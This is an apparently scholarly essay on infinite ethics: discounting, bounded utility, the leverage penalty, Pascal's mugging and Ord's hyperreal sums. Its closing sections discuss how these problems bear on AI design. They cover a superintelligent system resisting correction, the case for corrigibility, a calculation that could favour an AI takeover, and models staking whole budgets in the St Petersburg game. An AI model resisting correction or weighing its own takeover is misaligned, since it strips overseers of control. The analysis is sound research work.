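If every period has utility *m*, the discounted sum is *m*/(1 − β). *Risk Sensitivity and Stationary Equilibrium in Incomplete Markets* (2026), an economics paper, uses this fact to show that adding a constant to a saver's utility in every period changes the total value but not the best policy. If no period's utility exceeds *m*, the total can't exceed *m*/(1 − β). With β at 0.99 a year, an endless life worth 1 unit a year is worth 100 units in total. Even Pascal's heaven therefore has a finite value, as long as each year's utility is capped.

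Discounting also preserves small differences. Adding one unit to the first year of that endless life raises its value from 100 to 101, whereas adding one unit to an ordinary infinite total leaves it unchanged. The alternating streams 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, which could not be ranked using Svensson's swaps, are worth about 50.25 and 49.75. This doesn't contradict Basu and Mitra's theorem, which assumes both Pareto and finite anonymity. Discounting satisfies Pareto but violates finite anonymity, because swapping the welfare of an early generation with that of a later one changes the total.

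The main objection to discounting is that it values people's lives differently merely because of when they live. At 1 per cent a year, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 23,000 people in 1,000 years. Ramsey objected to this. A lower rate only delays the effect, since any constant rate eventually brings the value of a life arbitrarily close to zero.

A common defence of discounting is that later generations may never exist. If civilisation has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, the probability that it lasts *t* years is 0.99ᵗ. Weighting each year's welfare by that probability discounts the future without treating anyone as less important. This is a good reason to give uncertain benefits less weight, but it doesn't guarantee a finite sum. Someone who gives even a 1 per cent probability to civilisation lasting forever, with one unit of welfare a year, still has an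 infinite expected total. To keep the sum finite, they would have to be certain that the annual risk will never fall towards zero, or discount for time itself.

Discounting also has to outpace growth. If welfare grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount factor is 0.99, each year's term is 1.02 × 0.99 = 1.0098 times the one before, and the sum is infinite. If growth comes from settling space at a constant speed, any constant positive discount rate eventually outpaces it, because the volume settled grows only with the cube of time. But discounting doesn't limit how much value a single year can contain. If a mugger promises to deliver 3↑↑↑↑3 happy lives within a year, the same discount factor reduces the value of the promise by only about 1 per cent.

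Discounting over time doesn't help if space is infinite, because infinitely many people are then alive right now and the first term of the sum is already infinite or undefined. One could also discount for distance, but Beckstead and Thomas think it clear that the best kinds of lives should not count for less because they are far away. Discounting for distance would also lead two equally impartial agents in different galaxies to rank the same pair of worlds differently, each favouring the one with happier people nearby.

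### Which beliefs a utility function can survive

A utility function has a finite expectation under every possible belief if and only if it is bounded. This assumes the function is measurable, meaning that the probability of each range of values is defined. If utility always lies between −*M* and *M*, so does any probability-weighted average of it. If utility is unbounded, some outcome has a utility of at least 2 in absolute value, another of at least 4, another of at least 8, and so on. A belief that gives these outcomes probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on makes each of them contribute at least 1 in absolute value to the expectation, which is therefore infinite or undefined.

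An agent with unbounded utility has to rule out some beliefs. De Blanc's theorem shows that it can't use the universal prior if its utility function is computable. It needs a principled reason to assign lower probabilities to enormous stakes, beyond making its expected utility converge.

### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested such a reason. If a world contains *N* people, only a few of them can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others. Someone who doesn't know which person they are should therefore assign a probability of roughly 1/*N* to being one of those few. Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty and examined it in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Under this penalty, a mugger who raises the number of lives from a trillion to 3↑↑↑3 makes the claim less probable by the same factor, so the expected number of lives saved does not change.

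The penalty seems to make the agent impossible to convince. Suppose the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰) and then tears open the sky to prove his powers. The agent would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence to overcome a prior probability of one in a googolplex, and no human brain could take in that much. A hallucination would always be a more likely explanation. The agent would also have to reject a simple, well-tested theory of dark energy if it implied that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, because people alive today could prevent those lives by destroying themselves.

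Yudkowsky found a partial answer in Bayes's rule. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. Seeing it raises the probability of the mugger's claim from 1/*N* to a billion divided by *N*. Multiplying by *N* lives gives an expected billion lives for five dollars, so the agent pays. It responds in proportion to the evidence and ignores the size of the promise, which looks sensible from the outside, but it pays while almost certain that the mugger is lying. Yudkowsky was uneasy about this. If he saw the sky tear, he would ask whether such a tiny prior had been a mistake. This is reasonable for a thinker who can't work out all the consequences of their own assumptions, but it is hard to turn into a rule.

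The penalty does little harm for futures on the scale of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposed that the galaxies we can reach might support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that about 100 billion humans have so far been able to affect them. The prior probability of being one of those humans would then be about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which one gets quickly by looking around an ordinary room on Earth, if one takes the experience at face value.

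The leverage penalty alone doesn't keep expected utility finite. If the agent gives probability 1/*N* to saving *N* lives, 1/(*N* + 1) to saving *N* + 1 lives, and so on, each possibility contributes one expected life, so the sum is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined it with the usual penalty for complexity, which makes the contributions shrink. De Blanc's theorem implies that the sum can converge only if no program can calculate a positive lower bound for every hypothesis's probability, as one can for AIXI's prior. Hanson's argument counts people or, in a more general version, events in a finite network of causes, so it gives no reason to doubt a promise of one experience so intense that it is worth more than all those lives. Yudkowsky first called the problem "semi-open" and later changed this to "wide-open".

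### Beliefs with finitely many outcomes

In the discussion of Christiano's proof, one participant suggested that an agent should give positive probability to only finitely many outcomes at a time. Every expected utility is then a finite sum, and the St Petersburg gamble and Christiano's gamble G are both ruled out. The participant pointed out that finite brains can perhaps represent only finitely many possibilities, and that computers already replace the real numbers with a finite set of approximations, which seldom causes problems.

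Christiano replied that the list of ways the universe could be seems to be endless. If so, the agent has to stop listing them somewhere, and where it stops can decide the answer. A St Petersburg gamble cut off after 20 tosses is worth 20 units, and one cut off after 1,000 tosses is worth 1,000. A mugger could therefore change an agent's mind by mentioning a prize it had not thought of. The participant granted that the problem returns if each new possibility matters more than the last, even after weighting by its probability. If only finitely many outcomes are conceivable, one of them is the best, so utility was already bounded.

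### Garrabrant's proposal

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, proposed restricting utility functions and beliefs together. The agent would admit a utility function only if it is integrable under the universal semimeasure, meaning that its absolute value has a finite expectation under the kind of prior AIXI uses. This looks less drastic than a cap. For each gamble that a program can describe, the prior gives every outcome at least some fixed fraction of its probability in the gamble. A utility function that passes the test therefore has a finite expectation for all of those gambles, though not necessarily for gambles that no program can describe.

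Christiano replied that the only computable utility functions that pass are bounded. If a utility function is computable but unbounded, a program can search for outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on in absolute value, and build a gamble that assigns them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If that program is 500 bits long, the universal prior gives each outcome at least about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ times its probability in the gamble. Infinitely many outcomes then each contribute at least about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ in absolute value to the expectation, so it doesn't converge.

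Some unbounded utility functions do have a finite expectation, but no program can compute them. With outcomes numbered 1, 2, 3, …, let utility reach *n* only once the remaining outcomes together have a prior probability below 2⁻ⁿ. The expectation is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, although utility has no upper limit. If such a function stayed above any unbounded function that a program can compute, its expectation would be infinite too. It rises so slowly that an agent using it would treat almost any prize a mugger could name as barely better than much smaller ones, much as if its utility had a cap.

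## Giving infinite sums exact hyperreal values

In *Evaluating the Infinite* (September 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposes using hyperreal numbers instead of real numbers, so that adding one unit to an infinite total makes it exactly one unit larger. Capping utility, discounting the future and narrowing beliefs all keep the real numbers and change what the agent wants or believes.

Real numbers can't measure infinite totals. Suppose an endless series of happy years, each worth 1, had a real value *r*. The series is at least as good as *n* happy years followed by nothing, so *r* must be at least *n* for every whole number *n*, and no real number is that large. The same holds for any stream of non-negative utilities whose total grows without limit. The argument requires only that the method of assigning values agrees with ordinary addition for finite streams and never gives a better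 stream a lower value.

### Numbers made from sequences

A hyperreal number is represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers. The sequence (5, 5, 5, …) stands for 5, and (1, 2, 3, …) stands for an infinite number that Ord writes as ω. Arithmetic works position by position, so ω + 1 is (2, 3, 4, …) and 2ω is (2, 4, 6, …). Dividing 1 by ω gives (1, 1/2, 1/3, …), which is infinitesimal, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The number ω is larger than a million because its terms exceed a million from some position onwards.

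Sequences that differ at only finitely many positions stand for the same number. Sequences that differ at infinitely many positions are harder to handle. For example, multiplying (1, 0, 1, 0, …) by (0, 1, 0, 1, …) gives (0, 0, 0, …), but in ordinary arithmetic a product is zero only if one of the numbers multiplied is zero. So one of these sequences must equal 0 and the other 1.

A free ultrafilter decides which. It is a collection of sets of positions that count as "large", and two sequences stand for the same number if they agree on a large set. *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) gives the conditions:

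- The positions shared by two large sets form a large set.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The empty set is not large.
- For any set of positions, either it or the set of all remaining positions is large.
- For each position, some large set leaves it out.

These conditions imply that no finite set is large, and that either the set of odd positions or the set of even positions is large, but not both. The axiom of choice guarantees that free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down.

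The hyperreals obey the same basic laws as the real numbers. Under the transfer principle, every first-order statement (one about numbers but not about sets of numbers) that is true of the reals is also true of the hyperreals. For example, *x* + 1 is always larger than *x*. Abraham Robinson developed the system in the 1960s to make calculus with infinitesimals rigorous. Mathematicians who use it normally round their final results to a real number or ∞, whereas Ord keeps the unrounded answer.

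### Adding up to ω

Ord evaluates an infinite sum by treating the sequence of its running totals as a hyperreal. This amounts to adding the terms from the first to the ω-th.

| Sum | Running totals | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … | 1, 3, 6, 10, … | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
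| 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … | 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, … | 1 − 1/2^ω |

The first *n* whole numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, and the fourth row replaces *n* with ω. In the last row, the ordinary answer is 1, and the hyperreal answer is smaller by an infinitesimal, which one can round off.

If the terms are the utilities of successive years, the method assigns a value to an endless future without discounting. Raising the utility of any year raises the total by the same amount, so the method satisfies Pareto for years. It also satisfies finite anonymity, because swapping finitely many years leaves the running totals unchanged from some point on.

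Some infinite totals are much smaller than others. If only the years numbered 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are good, the total is the square root of ω, rounded down, which is less than any fixed fraction of ω. Ord applies this to the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1979 scheme, in which a civilisation makes a finite supply of energy last forever by hibernating for exponentially longer periods. The civilisation would still experience infinitely many years, which people usually take to be as good as never hibernating. On Ord's account, the value of those years may be only about the logarithm of ω.

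Marcus Pivato explored hyperreal totals for endless generations in a 2008 working paper. Ord had independently suggested the idea to Bostrom in 2004, and it appears in Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics*. The hyperreal is built from running totals of a world's values. Bostrom explains that building it from the values themselves would not work, because changing finitely many of them would leave the number the same. The results can be multiplied by probabilities. Suppose one act leads for certain to a world worth ω + 2, and another leads to a world worth ω with probability *p* and otherwise to one worth ω + 3. The second act is better if *p* is below 1/3, which we could not work out from a ranking of the three worlds alone.

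The method ranks no more streams than the older overtaking criterion, unless one commits to a particular ultrafilter. That criterion says a stream is better if its running total is ahead from some time onwards, which is exactly when its hyperreal total is higher on every ultrafilter. Ord compares the hyperreal numbers to π. We could do geometry without π, saying only that the area of a polygon approaches the area of a circle, but the mathematics would be needlessly harder.

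### Whole worlds and the choice of a centre

To value an infinite universe, Ord adds up the utility inside a sphere of radius 1, then radius 2, and so on. If utility is spread evenly with density ρ, the total is (4/3)πρω³. Saving a life anywhere adds that life's value to the total, so infinitarian paralysis disappears.

But the sphere needs a centre, and nothing in physics determines where it should be. Bostrom gives the example of a line of places with values …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. Starting from the place with value 1 and expanding in both directions gives totals of 1, 3, 5, …, or 2ω − 1. Starting from −1 gives −1, −3, −5, …, or −2ω + 1. Two observers a short distance apart, each centring the sphere on their own location, would therefore disagree about whether the same world was infinitely good or infinitely bad.

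The total also depends on how people are arranged. In the infinite hotel where one guest in three is happy, the total is about ω/3, but it rises to about 2ω/3 if the guests change rooms so that two rooms in every three hold a happy guest. A reader of Schmied's post, discussed below, noticed that a change could therefore make everybody worse off and still count as an improvement. If each guest also loses a tenth of a unit in the move, the new total is about 0.57ω, which is still above ω/3. The method satisfies Pareto for places and times, but not for people. Ord says he cannot see how to apply it to people without using their locations.

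In *A personal update on infinite ethics*, a 2026 reply, Schmied accepts these drawbacks. Moving infinitely many guests and choosing a new centre both match one arrangement with another, item by item. Anyone who wants ω + 1 to be larger than ω has already rejected such matching as a test of equal size, so Schmied treats the drawbacks as consequences of a single choice. This explains why they arise, but not why people who care only about welfare should care which room a happy guest sleeps in. Schmied is unsure how much the problem matters in practice, and asks whether any real action rearranges infinitely many things.

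Ord's method builds infinite values from finite parts, so it gives no value for a single, indivisible infinite good. In *How Infinitely Valuable Could a Person Be?*, Durham and Pruss use hyperreals for one such case, the value of a person. They want to capture the intuition that people are extremely valuable and roughly equal in value, and find that the extended reals have significant drawbacks for this purpose.

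### The value of the St Petersburg gamble

Ord values a gamble by keeping a running total of each payoff times its probability, from the smallest payoff to the largest. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the total rises by 1 at payoffs of 2, 4, 8 and so on. After payoff *n* it equals log₂ *n*, rounded down. The gamble is therefore worth *L*, which is log₂ ω rounded down. A probability *p* of playing it is worth *pL*, so a half chance of playing no longer has the same value as playing for certain.

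For gambles with both gains and losses, Ord's method is close to Easwaran's cut-off method, except that Ord keeps the whole sequence of running totals instead of taking its limit. So the Pasadena gamble gets a value infinitesimally close to 0.693.

The method also gives Pascal's heaven an exact value. If an eternity there is worth ω, wagering for God only when a coin lands heads is worth about ω/2, so mixed strategies like this one, which troubled Hájek, no longer tie with wagering outright. Even a one in a trillion chance of heaven beats *L*, because *L* is smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. Ord acknowledges that the method is fanatical. He suspects the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that people may sometimes choose an option that is not the best.

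The order of addition still matters. Adding the St Petersburg terms toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, which is infinitely many times *L*. Going by payoff has the advantage that the result depends only on the prizes and their probabilities. But it can misjudge a simple improvement, such as the Petrograd gamble, which pays one unit more in every case:

| Payoffs counted up to | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
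|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg total | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Petrograd total | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 3.875 |

Petrograd is ahead at most positions, but St Petersburg is ahead at every power of two from 2 onwards, by a margin that shrinks towards zero. The set of powers of two is large under some free ultrafilters, and under those Petrograd is worth infinitesimally less than St Petersburg, even though it always pays more.

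Ord admits that, under this method, doubling a gamble's prizes does not cleanly make it twice as good. He suggests instead ordering the outcomes from worst to best, as in Meacham's strips, and adding up utility along the line of probability from 0 to 1. This puts Petrograd ahead by 1, less an infinitesimal, on every ultrafilter. He hopes this approach could lead to values proportional to both the prizes and their probabilities.

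No method can give the St Petersburg gamble a hyperreal value that depends only on the prizes and their probabilities, doubles when every prize doubles, and equals the probability-weighted average when the gamble is split into parts. The gamble is the same as an even chance of 2 units or a St Petersburg gamble with every prize doubled, so its value *V* would have to satisfy *V* = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2*V* = 1 + *V*. The extended reals allow this, since ∞ = 1 + ∞, but no hyperreal number equals itself plus one. Adding by payoff avoids the contradiction by valuing the doubled gamble at 2*L* − 2 rather than 2*L*. Ord's alternative doubles the value correctly but makes a half chance of playing worth half a unit less than half the gamble.

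### Giving up continuity

Hyperreal values violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, as infinitely good outcomes always do. One can either drop the axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities. For example, if heaven is worth ω, a 1/ω probability of getting there is worth exactly one unit.

In the discussion of *Evaluating the Infinite* on the EA Forum, a reader asked why anyone should still calculate expected utility after giving up continuity, one of the axioms that justified it. Ord replied that continuity is obviously false when some things are infinitely better than others, and that he expected a version of the theorem to hold without it. Herzberg had already proved one in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager* (2011). It keeps completeness, transitivity and independence, and replaces continuity with a weaker condition that allows infinitesimal probabilities. It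 also requires the preferences to be "internal", a technical condition that ties them to the hyperreal construction. The theorem supports using hyperreal utilities, but it doesn't determine whether the value of the St Petersburg gamble is ω or *L*.

Other writers have used John Conway's surreal numbers, a larger system than the hyperreals. One surreal decision theory extends expected utility theory to infinite utilities, but only for problems with finitely many possible states. It can therefore handle Pascal's Wager but not the St Petersburg gamble.

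Infinite sums are harder to define with surreals. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … seems like it should equal ω, but it can't be defined as the smallest number above all the running totals, because ω − 1 and ω/2 are smaller than ω and also above them. Ord faces a similar problem, because he has no principled reason to stop his sums at ω rather than at another infinite hyperreal. He suggests choosing ω by fiat, as people once chose a platinum rod to define the metre. The surreals might give a better reason, since ω has a more special place among them.

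### When the ultrafilter decides

The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, …. The sum is (ω + 1)/2 if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, and −ω/2 if it contains the set of even positions. The choice of ultrafilter therefore determines whether a future with these utilities is infinitely good or infinitely bad.

Ord describes three ways to handle such sums. The most cautious is to call them undefined, which leaves us no worse off than ordinary mathematics does. The boldest is to choose one ultrafilter and accept all its answers. This gives every sum a value, but the choice is arbitrary and nobody can say exactly which ultrafilter was chosen. Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* (2026), a short notice of Ord's proposal, also objects that nothing settles which ultrafilter to use. Zame and Lauwers had shown why a complete ranking requires this sort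 of arbitrariness.

Ord takes a middle path, counting a claim as determinately true if it holds on every ultrafilter, determinately false if it holds on none, and otherwise indeterminate. It is determinately true that the sum above is infinite, that its size is less than ω, and that adding 7 to one term raises it by 7. Whether the sum is positive is indeterminate. Bostrom had noted that such indeterminacy may be welcome where our intuitions are also unclear. For example, a world with values 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1, … may be better than, worse than or equal to a world of zeros, depending on the ultrafilter.

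Averaging over the ultrafilters might remove some of the gaps. Intuitively, half of them count the odd positions as large and half count the even positions as large, which would give 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … an average value of ¼. Several established methods for summing divergent series, such as Abel summation, also give ¼. Schmied finds the idea reassuring, but nobody has yet defined the average properly.

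Another reader of Schmied's post gave an example that is harder to accept:

| | First stream | Second stream |
|---|---|---|
| Without a delay | 1, −1, 2, −2, … | −1, 1, −2, 2, … |
| After one empty year | 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … | 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … |

Under any ultrafilter, the two streams tie in one row and differ by an infinite amount in the other. Adding the same empty year to both can turn a tie into an infinite difference. The first stream has the advantage only because its good years come slightly earlier, and people who reject discounting wanted to avoid giving weight to timing.

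Ord also notes that for a continuous flow of utility, the method checks the total only at whole-number times. If every year is good in its first half and equally bad in its second, the total is zero at the end of each year, and the mid-year surplus never counts. Another problem arises when combining time with space. A world with ω utility in every year seems to be worth ω × ω = ω². But the stream 1, 3, 5, 7, … has running totals 1, 4, 9, 16, …, so it is also worth ω², although it is worse in every year. Ord suggests expanding a region through space and time together instead of summing over one dimension and then the other.

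### Bounded utility and discounting

Ord argues that it was premature to adopt bounded utility or discounting to avoid infinities, because both change how we rank ordinary finite options in order to solve a technical problem that may have a technical solution.

His argument is stronger against discounting, because someone who discounts only to keep totals finite can now compare many endless streams without discounting. Infinite totals are also hard to avoid, even under realistic assumptions. Suppose civilisation certainly faces a constant yearly risk of ending, and we think any risk between 0 and 1 per cent is equally likely. Civilisation is then sure to end, but its expected duration is infinite, on the order of log ω years. However, *Divergent mathematical treatments in utility theory* finds that replacing standard analysis with nonstandard analysis can reverse results about discounting,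 and that evidence alone cannot settle which to use.

As a case against bounded utility, the argument answers only one objection to unbounded utility, which is that ∞ makes unequal gambles tie. Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* says that extending the real numbers avoids none of its contradictions. This is right because the proofs don't assume that utilities are real numbers. Adding by payoff gives Christiano's gamble G the same value however one groups its outcomes. Improving every part of a mixture can therefore leave the whole no better, which violates dominance.

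The version with payoffs of +1, −2, +4, −8, … shows this more clearly. Its running total alternates between ½ and 0, so the ultrafilter selects one of the two values that Christiano's pairings gave. If it selects ½, a mixture of gambles that are each worth 0 is worth more than 0. If it selects 0, adding a half chance of +1 to a set of gambles that are each worth 0 makes no difference. Averaging the two values gives ¼, as Goodsell's symmetry principles do, but does not resolve the conflict.

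Ord accepts that his method breaks a version of the sure-thing principle. If Dyson's hibernating future is worth exactly *L*, an agent should be indifferent between that future and a St Petersburg ticket, even though the ticket is certain to pay a finite prize that the agent will regret accepting. Ord considers denying that any guaranteed infinite outcome can be worth as little as *L*. The gamble would then rank above every finite outcome and below every infinite one, as it does for Russell and Isaacs. But sparse infinite futures seem to have such values, so his best guess is that the principle fails in infinite cases. Defenders of unbounded utility already had to make the same concession.

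In the discussion of Christiano's post, one supporter of hyperreal utilities agreed that they don't solve St Petersburg gambles, and recommended them only for describing and comparing worlds that might contain infinite value. This use avoids Christiano's contradictions as long as the agent considers only finitely many possible worlds at a time, as in Bostrom's choice between worlds worth ω, ω + 2 and ω + 3.

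## Whether an AI's designers must settle these problems

Hyperreal totals, caps and discounts all have serious costs, so anyone who builds an AI to maximise expected utility has to choose between imperfect rules. The argument for making that choice early has four steps:

- A powerful AI will act on some rule when the stakes are extreme, whether or not anybody chose the rule deliberately.
- A bad rule could leave the AI unable to choose, let people manipulate it, or make it give up everything for a remote chance of something better.
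- People may find the rule hard to change once the AI is running.
- The designers should therefore find a good rule before they build the AI.

The AI will almost certainly act on some rule, but its designers can choose one without knowing how to compare infinite worlds. They could program it to pick an option at random when its calculations fail, or to stop and ask its operator.

But the AI also has to recognise when to stop and ask. For De Blanc's agent, every untried action has infinite or undefined expected utility, so it would ask about everything. Carlsmith's $5,000 donation raises the same difficulty, since even a small probability that evidential decision theory is right can give an everyday choice infinite stakes. The designer would have to tell the AI which remote possibilities to ignore, and doing so would already partly answer the problem of extreme stakes.

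### What a bad rule could do

An AI whose expected utilities are infinite or undefined would probably still act. In standard computer arithmetic, ∞ − ∞ gives a special value meaning "not a number", and any test of whether that value is greater than another returns "false". A program that starts with the first option on its list and switches only when it finds a higher value would therefore stay with the first option, whatever it was. The designers would notice this in testing if it happened often, but they could easily miss it if it happened only in rare cases.

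Manipulation is a more serious worry, because someone may deliberately look for those rare cases. The trader in Christiano's example has to offer a gamble with unlimited prizes, and a participant in that discussion pointed out that this makes the agent hard to exploit in practice. But a mugger needs only a threat or promise that the agent can't completely rule out, so anyone who can message the AI could try.

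In a discussion of the Singularity Institute's 2011 list of open problems, one reader warned that until someone solved Pascal's mugging, a rational agent might spend all its resources on a remote chance of escaping this universe. Another replied that only unbounded utility functions have this problem, and described the simplest bounded one, which gives every future a utility of either 1 or 0. To compare two plans, the AI would simulate a couple of hundred futures and count the good ones. If a good future meant surviving for at least a billion years, the AI would refuse any wager that made that less likely.

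Participants in the same discussion found two flaws in this design. Once the world was good enough to count as 1, the AI would care only about keeping it that way. It might preserve the Earth as it was and use up the rest of the galaxy to guard against disasters. And if the designers defined a good future so narrowly that the best available plan had one chance in 10⁹⁹ of reaching it, the AI would sacrifice everything else for that chance, because every other outcome would be worth 0. Capping utility therefore doesn't guarantee caution, which also depends on which outcomes the function values at 0.

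Christiano found that unbounded utility also failed on practical questions, such as how bad an AI takeover would be. When he treated value as proportional to population, no common-sense adjustment gave a coherent answer.

For example, suppose we are almost certain that the future can hold at most 10⁴⁰ lives, but we give one chance in a million to a theory of physics that allows 10⁸⁰ lives, and one in a trillion to a theory that allows 10¹⁶⁰.

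| Theories we take into account | Expected lives lost if humanity loses the future |
|---|---|
| The likely one | about 10⁴⁰ |
| The likely one and the one-in-a-million one | about 10⁷⁴ |
| All three | about 10¹⁴⁸ |

Each less likely theory makes the earlier ones irrelevant, so the answer depends on a guess about the strangest theory anyone has thought of so far. If a misaligned AI were slightly more likely than people to discover the last kind of physics and fill the universe with happy lives, the calculation would even favour a takeover by the AI.

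This is a practical problem for an AI that uses such a function, because it might need to judge how much its own safety matters. But people can judge that a takeover would be terrible without calculating expected populations. The difficulty Christiano raises is therefore a good reason not to give a machine this utility function, but a weaker reason to think that designers must first find a better one.

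### Whether people could change the rule later

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why an early mistake might last in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI. People correct an ordinary AI by shutting it down and editing its code. But a system much more intelligent than people could acquire new hardware, alter its own software or create other agents. It would also have a reason to resist correction, since an agent is usually less likely to achieve its goal if people replace that goal with another.

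A "corrigible" system reasons as though it might be flawed and lets people correct it. By 2014, nobody had found a satisfactory way to specify this. One test problem was to design preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it any reason to press the button itself or stop others from pressing it.

The urgency of infinite ethics therefore depends on whether designers can build a corrigible AI, which would let them replace a bad rule for extreme stakes when they discover it. Otherwise, any mistake in the AI's goals could be permanent, and designers could make such mistakes in many areas besides its treatment of infinity.

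Corrigibility doesn't remove the danger entirely. An AI could hand its owner's savings to a mugger before anybody could shut it down. People might also fail to notice a bad rule until the AI had done something they couldn't undo.

### How research agendas ranked the problem

Infinite ethics tended to appear in lists of open philosophical questions but mostly not in plans for technical work. One of the 30 entries on the Singularity Institute's 2011 list is how to assign "measure", or weight, to beings in an infinite universe. The institute admitted alongside the list that its research priorities were unclear. It also left open which problems people would have to solve and which a successful friendly AI could solve for itself, so including a question did not mean that designers had to answer it first.

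A couple of years later, Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, listed infinite ethics in *Research interests I don't currently have time to develop alone*. The list also covered surveillance, the apparent absence of aliens, and "oracle" AIs that only answer questions. Armstrong invited readers to help with anything from a conversation to a joint paper.

Soares and Fallenstein left the topic out of MIRI's agenda. They looked for problems that were concrete enough for immediate progress, neglected by other researchers, important for safe AI in particular, and unsafe to leave to AI systems. They included decision theory, whose study they traced back to Pascal, but focused on how an agent should work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not in fact take. They did not discuss what an agent should do if every available action has infinite expected utility. They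 gave no reason for leaving this out, but philosophers and economists were already working on infinite value, so it was less neglected than some of the topics they included.

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* mentions infinite ethics in passing, as an example of how hard it is to decide which values an AI should have. It gives more attention to problems such as how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near certainty of expensive damage. That problem also requires a rule for small probabilities, but all the quantities are finite.

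In 2019 Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer on decision theory, included "Infinite/multiversal/astronomical ethics" in *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*. Dai asked whether we should care much more about a universe that can carry out more computation, and whether we need to discount value across space or time. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent extreme suffering, has published a more detailed list of open questions about infinity. One is whether our decisions matter mostly through agents nearly identical to us, or through the much larger number of agents that share only our general way of deciding.

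One commenter offered Dai an almost entirely different list, which prioritized clarifying what it means for a machine to have goals, setting out the case that advanced AI is dangerous, and testing whether people can divide difficult thinking into small tasks. The commenter also thought utility functions did little to explain what an agent is, while Dai found them theoretically appealing and useful in practice. If the commenter is right, designers may never face the infinite sums in the form that worried the friendly AI researchers.

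### Systems that nobody gave a utility function

Developers train current language models on text and feedback instead of writing down a utility function. They also guide the models with written principles for how to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. A model with no explicit utility function has no infinite sum to calculate, so de Blanc's theorem does not apply to it directly.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that language models don't pursue a final goal by any available means. If someone asks a model to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will look for better machines and materials. According to the paper, there is no chance it will suggest using human flesh, because training doesn't separate its knowledge from its values.

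The figure of zero is too strong, and the paper acknowledges that a model might have read discussions of this exact example. The argument also concerns how a model answers a request, which is weaker evidence about how an agent will act over a long task. But the argument does show why "a machine that blindly follows a formula" is a poor description of a language model.

Researchers can still look for a utility function that describes a trained system's choices. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts and used the ones each model accepted to estimate its utility function and risk aversion. Such estimates describe behaviour only over the range of payoffs in the experiment, so they can't show whether utility has an upper limit. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models' choices fitted prospect theory, a psychological account of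 how people depart from expected utility, and the results varied with how a scenario framed the options. A model whose preferences change with the wording may not have a single utility function.

### How language models answer the St Petersburg game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 language models for the most they would pay to play the St Petersburg game, with prizes of $2, $4, $8 and so on. The newest models were from April 2026. They asked each question 10 times at a temperature of 0, where a model's answers barely vary, and 30 times at 0.7, where they vary more. They then took each model's median answer.

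Most models' bids seemed cautious. At a temperature of 0, 25 of the 28 models made finite bids, and the median was $20. At 0.7, 26 made finite bids, and the median was $10. When the researchers told the models to work out the expected payout first, which is infinite, 23 still made finite bids.

The results differed when the researchers changed the game. The table shows how many of the 28 models followed the arithmetic or the budget to its limit, and this count includes some infinite bids.

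| Version of the game | Bid at the limit | Models at temperature 0 | Models at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play stops after 20 tosses | $21, the expected payout | 25 | 26 |
| 100 plays with a budget of $10,000 | $100 a play, the whole budget | 15 | 13 |
| A budget of $100 or $10,000 | The whole budget | 13 | 13 |

The game that stops after 20 tosses never pays more than the full game, and sometimes pays less. Yet nearly every model valued it at $21 or more, while the median bid for the full game was $10 or $20. Many models must therefore have offered more for the worse gamble. This violates stochastic dominance, a principle that even the most permissive theories of risk usually include.

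The bids of a whole budget are more alarming. Someone who pays $10,000 for one play has one chance in 8,192 of getting at least that much back. Someone who pays $100 a play for 100 plays has less than one chance in 50 of breaking even. A person with $10,000 and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would pay about $14 for one play. So once they had a budget, nearly half the models gave answers that suggested they would stake all of it on a remote chance.

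The models may not behave this way with real money. The researchers asked for a single number and turned off step-by-step reasoning for most of the models, and mentioning a budget may have suggested the budget itself as the answer. But the results show that a model's sensible answer to a famous puzzle is poor evidence of how it will treat a slightly different one.

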